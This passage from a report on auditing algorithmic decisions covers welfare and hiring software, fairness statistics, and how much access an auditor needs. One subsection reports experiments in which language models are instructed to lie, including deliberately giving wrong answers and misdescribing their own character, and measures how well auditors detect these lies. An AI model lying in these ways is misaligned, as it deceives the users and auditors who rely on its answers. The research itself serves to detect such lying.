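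Offices received the complaints and sometimes agreed with them, but they treated a fault in the software as a series of separate mistakes. When they corrected one person's debt, they left the calculation unchanged for everybody else.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance. During the 2010s, its tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit from many families over small errors, such as a missing document or a fee not paid in full. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters and refused them affordable repayment plans.

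From 2013 a risk model scored applications for the benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials got no explanation for a high score. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

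Dutch parents who lost childcare benefits objected, hired lawyers and went to court. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families who had used the same childminding agency and whose benefits the tax authority had stopped. He found that the authority had treated the families unfairly and said it should compensate them, but it did not follow his recommendation at the time. One of the authority's own lawyers had reached a similar conclusion that March, and managers had set her advice aside. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court supported the authority's practice of reclaiming the full benefit. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice.

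The demands for repayment and the discrimination went uncorrected for different reasons. The parents knew about the demands, understood that they were unfair and found the right offices, but, as in Australia, they were not heard. The Dutch Ombudsman, unlike the Australian one, identified the injustice, but he could only recommend a remedy.

The discrimination is closer to New York's problem, since parents did not know that a model was scoring them, let alone that a foreign nationality could raise the score. They could complain about the bill but not about how the authority had selected them. (The model did not select everyone. The 232 families, for instance, came to the authority's attention through a fraud investigation into their childminding agency.)

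### Can better channels fix this?

Supporters of acting on complaints can reply that the complaint channels in these cases were bad, and that governments can build better ones. They usually propose telling people about the software, letting them complain as a group, and letting organisations complain for them.

The next American notice laws show how far the first of these can go. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have violated civil rights law if they fail to notify employees that they use AI for certain employment decisions. But the state has postponed the rules on what the notice must contain. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, is more specific:

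| What the applicant learns | New York City | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| That the employer uses a tool | Yes | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| The tool's name | Not required | Yes |
| What the tool is for | The qualifications and characteristics it assesses | Its purpose and the kind of decision |
| The data and their sources | On request or on a website | Yes |
| The main reasons for a rejection | Not required | Not required |

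Connecticut's applicants will be able to name the tool when they complain. New York asks complainants to do this but doesn't make employers tell them which tool was used. Applicants in Connecticut will still have little reason to suspect a fault. Cunningham and Witt note that earlier versions of the state's bill would have made employers give the main reasons for a decision against somebody, but legislators removed this requirement. Legislators also dropped the yearly bias audit that New York requires, so applicants won't have group results to look at. Wright and colleagues found in New York that when employers ignore the notice law, applicants don't know there is anything to report, and any notice law has this weakness.

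Group complaints help people who can't judge their own case, because members can compare what happened to them. Applicants for the same job rarely know each other, but a court can bring them together once someone sues. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday, while New York's department got two complaints in two years. The comparison is rough, since the lawsuit covers the whole country and concerns possible discrimination rather than missing paperwork. Even so, it suggests that many rejected applicants have a grievance and will come forward if there is a well-publicised case they can join.

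The best numbers on representative bodies come from Weil and colleagues. In their survey, union membership went with an eightfold increase in the rate of complaints to government. Some of that may reflect differences between unionised and other workplaces. It also starts from a very low base. Even if 1.4% of wronged workers without a union reported violations to an agency, eight times that would be:

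1.4% × 8 = 11.2%

Almost nine in ten would still not report them. Unions also have less to offer job applicants, who don't yet belong to the workplace.

Organisations seem more useful once a dispute has started, because they can turn one person's problem into a challenge to the whole system. Legal aid lawyers did this with Amato's debt, after years of individual appeals that had changed nothing for anyone else. The groups that challenged SyRI won without having to show that the software had wrongly flagged a particular person.

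Such groups can take on only a few cases, and they need some evidence to start. In New York, Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already begun collecting it by searching for posted audits. Timko and Schmidt report that the 32 companies DCWP reviewed came from the resulting publications. The department got 16 times as many leads from those publications as from complaints.

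## Can a standard written in advance catch the harm?

The researchers could search for posted audits in New York only because a law specified what employers had to calculate and publish. When hardly anyone complains, finding harm depends mostly on rules like this, and they reveal only the kinds of harm they require employers to measure. An employer can fully comply with a badly designed rule and still reject people unfairly.

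### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other American agencies issued guidelines on employers' hiring tests. The agencies could not investigate every test, so they needed a quick way to pick out the worst. Under the EEOC's guidelines (2024 edition), if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's rate, that is generally evidence of "adverse impact", a substantially worse result for that group. The employer then has to show that the test measures something the job requires.

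The four-fifths rule's ratio of 0.8 has never been a legal limit, as Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, though software developers often treat it as one. Courts don't always require an employer to defend its test when the ratio is lower, especially if few people applied, and a higher ratio does not clear the employer.

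In one example, two firms each hire 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have pointed to discrimination against men.

A significance test estimates whether chance could explain such a gap. Bommasani and colleagues used a common one, the z-test:

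p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

- s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group.
- s₂ is the selection rate of the group under examination.
- n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups.
- p is the selection rate for both groups together.

The denominator of the second formula is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, and z is the observed gap as a multiple of it. The usual threshold is 1.96. If a tool treated both groups alike, z would reach that threshold against the second group by chance in about one test in 40.

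For the firm with ten men and ten women, z is 0.5. For the firm with 100 of each, it is 1.6, still below the threshold. A firm with 1,000 of each would fail, with a z of 5.2. Requiring both a low ratio and a significant gap therefore protects employers from accusations based on bad luck, but a small employer could hire women at two-thirds the rate of men every year and never fail. The guidelines partly address this by letting agencies consider results over a longer period, or from the same hiring test in similar circumstances elsewhere.

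### Averages that hide the gap

Combining more results makes the test more sensitive, but it can also make a real gap disappear. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, and groups A and B each send 1,000 applicants to each job:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Second job | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
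| Both jobs | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.0 |

In each job the gap is far too large to be chance:

z = (0.60 − 0.40) ÷ √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] = 8.9

An auditor who combined the two jobs would report perfect equality, but that would not help someone in group A who wants the first job and not the second.

Combining results can also suggest bias that doesn't appear when the results are examined separately. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women, a ratio just under 0.8. When statisticians looked at each department separately, they found no general pattern of bias against women. Women were more likely than men to have applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

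The pymetrics records show that the first problem is real. No racial group's overall ratio was below 0.8, and the gaps appeared only position by position. Bommasani and colleagues counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, after a correction for the number of tests:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tested positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
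| Group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The gaps in these positions were so large that more than a quarter of Black applications would have had a different result if Black applicants had been selected at the same rate as the most selected group. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham to imagine a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and said the researchers had found roughly that.

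Sorting the jobs by occupation revealed little more, because the ratios for Black and Asian applicants were at least 0.8 in every occupational group except architecture and engineering, even where individual positions fell below 0.8. Analyzing sex and race separately also hid much of the adverse impact. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women in general, but about 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. New York City's law requires auditors to check combinations of race and sex. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance does not address the difference between overall and per-position ratios, and that its sample calculation appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. Pymetrics' software would have appeared acceptable under that method.

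Roughly 19 positions, about a quarter of those with adverse impact against Black applicants, accounted for 80% of the applications affected. A regulator could examine that few one by one if it had the figures.

### False alarms and missing answers

Testing positions separately means running hundreds of tests, and some will fail by chance. The researchers had enough data to test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. If one test in 40 gives a false alarm, even a perfectly fair tool would produce about 19 statistically significant gaps.

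They dealt with this through the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the positions by p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, starting with the smallest. It then looks for the last position whose p-value is no higher than:

(rank ÷ number of tests) × 0.05

That position and all those above it count as significant. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among them to 5%. It reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82 (10.6%).

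A standard has to specify which of those figures counts, because otherwise a vendor can choose the strictest correction and a plaintiff can choose none. The lower figure better describes the vendor's software as a whole. But an investigator already looking at one employer runs only a few tests, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement.

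Missing data are a bigger problem. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, and employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers tested a position for a group only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, so more than half of the 1,746 positions dropped out of the analysis for Black applicants. They expect that they undercounted the positions and people affected, which seems likely, but the percentages could be too high or too low because people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

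An employer could exploit this by never asking about race, but the 1978 guidelines call for employers to keep records by race and sex. If an employer hasn't kept them and a group is underrepresented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

The study is also limited to one vendor, whose tests are games, so résumé software may behave differently. The researchers did not know who would have done the job well, whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model, or whom the employers finally hired. The final hires matter because, under the guidelines' "bottom line" policy, federal agencies usually won't examine the separate parts of a hiring process that shows no adverse impact as a whole. A biased screening tool could therefore escape attention if recruiters later favoured the group it had disadvantaged, even though this would not help the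 people it had already rejected.

### Rejected by the same software everywhere

The pymetrics records also show a harm that no comparison of groups would detect. Pymetrics reused applicants' game results, and 42 of its models served more than one company, so someone who applied to four employers may have had fewer separate chances than they thought.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all. If the decisions had been independent, with each rejecting the average 41.8% of applications, the figure would have been much lower:

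0.418⁴ = 3%

That is only a rough comparison, since some positions rejected more people than others. Bommasani and colleagues accounted for this and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain. But in an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, rejection everywhere was about as common as it would be if the decisions were independent.

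The researchers also had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants would have had to apply for about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

A tool could do this equally to people of every race and have an impact ratio of 1.0. Discrimination law would mostly not apply, because people with an unusual way of playing games are not a protected group. A legislator could write a rule against it, for instance by limiting how long a vendor may reuse a result, but only after someone had noticed the problem, and measuring it took records from 156 employers.

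### Employers who decide that the rule does not apply

Even a well-designed calculation won't catch harm if employers can decide that they don't have to do it. New York City's law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, software meets that definition only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

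Two employers can therefore use the same model on similar applicants while only one of them needs an audit. If the other says that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the résumé, the law doesn't cover its tool. An outsider can't check this without watching the recruiters at work.

*Null Compliance*, the 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, is named after this problem, since a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York, which may be the law's clearest effect on behaviour.

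The audits that employers published looked suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began.

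Employers have a reason to hide bad results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low one does not break it. But a published low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, which may cost far more than the city's penalties. At $1,500 a day, a year without a posted audit would cost at most:

$1,500 × 365 = $547,500

In practice it has cost far less, because the city has hardly enforced the law. The reports also left out about a fifth of the ratios, because the city lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people.

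The state comptroller's later review found potential violations even among companies that had posted audits, which gives more reason to doubt the audits. Too few audits are public for anyone to show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### When two kinds of fairness conflict

An impact ratio compares how often different groups are selected, but it doesn't measure whether the software judged people correctly. A standard that also covers mistakes has to specify which kinds, and it usually can't require the rates of every kind to be equal across groups.

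A hypothetical model flags welfare claims for investigation. Two groups each submit 1,000 claims. In group A, 200 claims contain errors, and in group B, 100 do. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the claims with errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 200 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
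| Share of correct claims wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all claims flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 47% |

People with correct claims are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, which seems fair, but more than half of the flags in group B are wrong, compared with a third in group A. Investigators who treat every flag alike will waste more of their time on group B and bother more innocent people there.

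The city could try to make a flag equally reliable in both groups. If the model still caught 80 of the 100 claims with errors in group B, it could wrongly flag only 40 correct ones:

80 ÷ (80 + 40) = 67%

Then 40 of the 900 correct claims in group B, or 4.4%, would lead to a needless investigation, compared with 10% in group A. An honest person in group A would be more than twice as likely to face one. Flagging the same share of each group's claims would make the groups unequal on both of the other measures.

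Better engineering can reduce this conflict but can't remove it. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version of it using three conditions: a given risk score means the same likelihood of finding something in both groups, honest people get the same average score in both, and so do people with something to find. No score can meet all three unless both groups have the same share of people with something to find or the model makes no mistakes.

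The best-known dispute of this kind was about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who had not reoffended within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were largely correct, so an auditor could have passed or failed the software depending on which measure the standard used.

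The underlying rates may be wrong. If a city has investigated group A more often than other groups, it will have found more errors there, and a model trained on those records will treat the group as riskier than it is. No measure based on the same records can reveal this.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to get its standards right before using a model. The city wanted to choose more fairly which welfare applicants to investigate, and to avoid another childcare benefits scandal. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on the model, called Smart Check, in June 2025.

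Smart Check scored new applications on 15 characteristics, such as whether the person had applied for benefits before. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, brought in outside experts, and tested the model for bias. They also consulted a council that included welfare recipients, and the council opposed the whole project.

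The early tests showed that the model, which had learned from about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers gave some of the past cases more weight and others less, then trained the model again, and the gap nearly closed.

In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation. The city dropped it that November.

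The tests on old data failed to predict what happened with new applicants, but the city had also decided to run a pilot, measure the results and be willing to stop, and the pilot worked. The failed tests therefore don't prove that standards are ineffective when a government takes them seriously. Few of the 1,600 applicants could have known that the model was biased, so finding the problem through complaints would probably have taken much longer. With so few applications, some of the reversal may have been chance, but that would not be a reason to keep a model that did no better than the staff.

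The welfare recipients, by contrast, objected to any use of a model to treat them as suspects. As with SyRI, testing the model for accuracy or bias could not resolve that objection.

### What a better standard would specify

Defenders of advance standards can reply that all this shows only that some standards are badly written, and for New York they are largely right. Wright and colleagues propose changes that need no new science. The standard would cover any system that turns an applicant's data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Employers would also file their audits in one format in one public place, where a missing report would be easier to notice.

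The calculation is also fixable. A better standard would require results for each position, and then a combined figure that adds up the gaps within positions instead of throwing all the applicants together. The combined figure would help with small employers, whose separate results are too few to test. The standard would name the significance test and the correction, and say what happens when race data are missing. (How many cases an auditor needs is a question in itself.)

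An audit should also use the employer's real cut-off, not the median that New York's rules use for tools that give scores. Suppose 53% of group A and 47% of group B score above the median, so that group B's rate is a comfortable 0.89 of group A's. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width and the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio of their interview rates is about 0.73. A vendor can bring its own ratio close to 1 by recommending nearly everyone and leaving the employer to pick from the top of the list.

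Raghavan and Kim have a related worry about developers who build models to satisfy a ratio. A court looks at the ratio after the fact to decide whether an employer has something to explain, but a developer who aims for it from the start may neglect everything else. A tool that picked applicants by tossing a coin would have an impact ratio of about 1 and still be a poor way to hire. Raghavan and Kim argue that regulators should use the extra information available during development, when a company or auditor can try several measures of fairness that would be impossible to calculate later.

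The most important of those checks is whether the tool works. Burrows (2026), a former head of the EEOC, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is whether it measures what the job requires. The 1978 guidelines require evidence of this only from employers whose tests show adverse impact. For software that rejects thousands of people, it seems reasonable to require it from everyone. That would cost vendors money, but without evidence that their scores predict good work, they are selling something close to random selection.

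Amsterdam's experience suggests also running a trial on real cases, comparing the model with human decision-makers and stopping if the trial produces a result specified in advance. Staff could decide without seeing the model's score, so that a bad model would hurt nobody. But the city would then learn less about applicants whom staff never investigated, unless it also checked some at random.

The reply is weaker on the choice between measures of fairness. A standard can and should name one, because otherwise the vendor will choose. But a legislator who protects honest claimants equally must accept either flags that are less reliable for one group or a model that catches a smaller share of the errors in the other, and people may reasonably object to both. A standard also cannot list harms that nobody has thought of. Before the pymetrics study, even an excellent rule on impact ratios would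 not have covered the people whom the same software kept rejecting.

#### A standard that the government no longer wants

Even a good rule depends on officials' continued support, and the American government is dismantling the one that most of this research relies on. The EEOC explained how to apply it to software in *Title VII and AI* (2023) but has since withdrawn that guidance. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, 2026). Its lawyers argued that a rule based on unequal results alone pushes employers to consider race in order to avoid such results.

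That is a serious objection to treating 0.8 as a target, and Raghavan and Kim have a similar worry about developers. It is less convincing against the guidelines, which use the ratio to decide which tests need a justification. An employer whose test measures what the job requires can keep it, as long as no equally good alternative has less effect on the group.

The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026). *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (Law360) reports that the plan went to the White House for review. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep the records needed to compare groups. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their staff, and in December it voted 2–1 to do so, according to *Trump's EEOC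 overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate an impact ratio, but the commission had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

None of this changes the statute, and National Law Review notes that courts may keep using the guidelines' principles after the EEOC has withdrawn them. It also advises employers to keep their records, because a company that throws them away may lose the best evidence in its defence.

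## How much access to a system does an audit need?

A good standard is of little use to an auditor who can't get the evidence to apply it. An auditor's access can range from a website that only shows whether an application was accepted or refused to the whole model and a record of everyone it has been used to assess. Companies usually offer less access than auditors want because they worry about trade secrets and their customers' privacy. How much access an auditor needs depends mostly on the question they are trying to answer.

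### Four kinds of access

Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate is 20% or higher.

With black-box access, an auditor can only submit applications and see the decisions. If the auditor invents two loan applicants who differ only in their postcode, and the bank refuses just one of them, the postcode must have made the difference. But if the bank's model estimates a 5% chance of default for one applicant in another such pair and 8% for the other, and the bank lends to both, the auditor never learns that the postcode counted against one of them.

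An auditor with grey-box access can see some of the model's internals, such as the estimates behind its loan decisions. These estimates can show how close a decision was, and whether an input counts against people who still get the loan. Those borrowers may pay a higher interest rate if the bank also uses the estimate to set rates.

White-box access means having the whole model, including its parameters. The auditor can trace the calculation from a postcode to a higher estimate and search directly for combinations of answers that produce strange results. This helps explain why the model treats two people differently, though the calculation inside a large neural network can be hard to interpret even with every parameter available.

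Outside-the-box access lets an auditor examine material about a model, such as its training data, documentation, code and internal tests. An auditor examining a bank's lending model might find that it was trained on loans from a period when the bank rarely lent in some districts, or that the bank's own staff had found the problem a year earlier. This kind of access is the best way to learn where a fault came from and whether the bank knew about it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

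To calculate selection rates, an auditor needs the bank's past decisions or a realistic set of applicants to run through the model, because the auditor can't learn from invented applicants how often the bank refuses real ones.

### Is testing the outputs enough?

Casper and colleagues think that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A form with 40 yes-or-no questions has about a trillion possible sets of answers, so an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them and has to guess which to try. Failures that appear only with unusual answers are easy to miss. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. If the bank has a rule that sometimes overrides the model, the auditor can't tell from the outputs whether a refusal came from the rule or the model. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning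 is still biased, and that explanations drawn from outputs alone are often unreliable.

Much of Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access concerns general-purpose AI. Such access lets auditors search more efficiently for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and retrain the model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it does not normally show. Companies have lobbied against granting this much access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

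*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It argues mainly against auditing only the training data, the training method or the design. The same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the developer's other choices, so an auditor who has read all the data still doesn't know how the finished model treats people. Black-box access lets the auditor query the model the company actually uses and gather evidence about it.

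Cen and Alur also see practical advantages in black-box tests. The tests reveal little about a company's methods, and an auditor can run them before launch and on situations that have not yet arisen. The same test works after the company redesigns its model and on a competitor's model. Testing human recruiters this way would mean gathering them all to judge a stack of applications, and they might behave better than usual while being watched. Software can judge the same applications again with little effort. Cen and Alur go too far when they say the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, and they later list the reliability of such evidence among the remaining problems.

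Cen and Alur accept that an auditor can't tell from a system's outputs what its developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's software for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and abuse. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training method might have made the company justify the weighting or abandon it.

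The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both would let every auditor query the model and accept that some audits need more access, but they differ over how often. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because nobody can design a separate audit for every system in use. For a bias audit like New York City's, they see no clear need for anything beyond queries and a realistic set of applicants. Casper and colleagues worry more about rare failures, which matter most when a single one could be disastrous.

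Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors always state what access they had, which would help no matter who is right about how much they need. A finding of no bias means much less from an auditor who saw 200 decisions than from one who had the whole model, and readers can't tell which access the auditor had unless the auditor discloses it.

### Measuring what access is worth

Neither paper measured how much extra access improves an audit. Goyal and colleagues did so in November 2026. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave them three tasks:

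| | Estimating a fairness gap | Checking whether answers are genuine | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Is this really the model's answer to this input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
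| Data | 4 to 100 answers per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the auditing network | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A classifier sorts cases into categories, in this case two. The size of the auditing network represents the auditor's computing power. The researchers also varied how much of the model the auditor could access. At the lowest level, it received only the decision or the reply. At the next, it also received a raw score or, for language models, information about the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. Further levels gave access to the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination of access, data and computing power 64 times.

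#### Fairness gaps

The classifiers judged invented people, each described by five numbers, including one for their group. The researchers trained some classifiers to treat the groups alike and others to treat them differently. They scored the auditor by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimate of the gap between groups and the true gap. If the true gap is 10 percentage points and the auditor estimates 13, the error is 3 percentage points, or 0.03.

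Seeing inside the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on how much data the auditor had. For networks of 10,000 parameters or more, extra data reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. It makes sense that seeing inside the model helped so little, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs.

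The result for computing power may not carry over to real audits, because an auditor can calculate the difference between two groups' selection rates on a laptop without training a network. The result for data probably carries over, and it suggests that a regulator who wants to check selection rates should ask for records before asking for the system's parameters. European regulators can already get data sets more easily than source code, which suits this kind of audit.

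#### Genuine answers

An audited party can supply misleading evidence, so Goyal and colleagues also tested whether an auditor can tell if a reported answer is genuine. They scored this task by AUROC, the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

With access to outputs alone, the auditor scored about 0.50, regardless of how much data and computing power it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, which brought the average with full access to about 0.69. That average includes runs with only one query per model, in which the auditor did little better than chance even with full access. More queries helped up to about 100 per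 model, and a larger network rarely helped.

This is the best evidence for Casper and colleagues' position. An auditor who has reason to doubt the answers can't resolve that doubt by collecting more answers.

#### Lies

The last task used existing transcripts in which a language model was asked whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". A separate instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right. The auditor saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

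One hidden layer provided most of the benefit of access. The layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Data could partly make up for missing access:

| Transcripts | Hidden layers visible | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

An auditor without access to the hidden layers needed 30 times as many transcripts to do almost as well as one with access. Making the auditing network 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. The benefit of access also varied between models. Using only the text of the reply, the auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a legal minimum level of access that is enough for one model may be too low for another.

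These scores fell sharply when the auditor was tested on kinds of lies it had not trained on. The new lies included denying knowledge of a dangerous subject, deliberately choosing a wrong answer about one, and misdescribing the model's own character. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the familiar lies and 0.67 on the new ones. (An AUROC of 0.99 does not mean that 99% of the auditor's verdicts were right.) When Llama and Mistral deliberately chose wrong answers, the auditor did no better than chance.

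When the auditor could see hidden layers, more training data made it slightly worse at detecting new lies. It may have learned to recognise signs that somebody had told the model to deceive, rather than signs of lying in general. Anyone using such a detector on a chatbot that screens job applicants would need to know what sort of lie to expect.

#### From the laboratory to an audit

The first two tasks used small models trained on synthetic data, and real applicants have far more than five characteristics. The language models were full-sized, but the lies came from a benchmark. The researchers also knew the right answer in every case and trained the auditor on those answers, which a real auditor seldom has. Better methods might achieve higher scores with the same access.

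The ranking of resources seems more reliable than the exact figures, because it has a clear explanation in each task. Auditors and companies can use it to negotiate access. If a lender refuses to open its model, an auditor checking whether the lender approves two groups at different rates can ask for more records instead and lose very little. But the auditor should not accept more records as a substitute when checking whether the lender's answers are genuine.

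### How many decisions an auditor needs

An auditor who is checking selection rates needs to know how many records to ask for. Too few, and a real gap will look like chance. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50% of one group and 40% of another, which gives an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. Auditors often aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

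n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power. For rates of 50% and 40%:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

With only 30 people in each group, the auditor would detect this 10-point gap about one time in eight. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so the auditor needs about 1,560 in each group to tell 50% from 45%.

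Groups are rarely the same size, and the total grows quickly as one of them shrinks. If the smaller group has the 40% rate, the auditor needs approximately:

| Smaller group's share of applicants | Total records | Records from the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 | 385 |
| 20% | 1,190 | 240 |
| 10% | 2,100 | 210 |
| 2% | 9,600 | 190 |

As the smaller group's share of applicants shrinks, the number of people an audit needs from that group falls by up to half, because the larger group's rate can be estimated almost exactly. But to include 190 people from a group that makes up 2% of applicants, the audit has to collect about 9,600 records.

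Few employers have that many for one job. A typical pymetrics position drew about 2,400 applications, and roughly 60% of applicants had no race on record. If that share held for each position, about 960 usable records would remain, enough to detect this gap only if the smaller group made up more than about a quarter of them. New York City also requires results for combinations of race and sex, whose groups are smaller still. This partly supports the city's decision to let auditors leave out groups below 2% of the data, but an audit of a single employer can therefore rarely protect those groups.

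An auditor with black-box access can submit a million invented applicants in an afternoon, but their selection rates depend on how the auditor invented them. New York's rules allow such test data only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant result. The rules don't specify how to create the data. They also forbid auditors from guessing an applicant's race or sex when it is missing.

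#### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur point out that the effect of missing data depends on what the auditor assumes at the start. In the usual statistical test, the auditor presumes that the tool complies and needs strong evidence to conclude otherwise. An employer that hands over few records then benefits, because the auditor can't prove noncompliance.

A law could require auditors to presume that a tool is non-compliant until the employer supplies enough evidence that it complies. Tutt's proposed hiring standard would likewise require the vendor to prove that its tool passes. Employers would then want to share their data. But a small employer with a fair tool might never have enough applicants to prove the tool is fair, unless it could combine its results with those of the vendor's other customers.

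New York City requires bias audits to use enough data for statistical significance but does not specify what the test should presume. A significance test usually starts from the assumption that the tool is fair, which it can reject but can't confirm. A fair tool can therefore never meet the requirement under that assumption, however much data the employer provides.

### Incomplete and invented records

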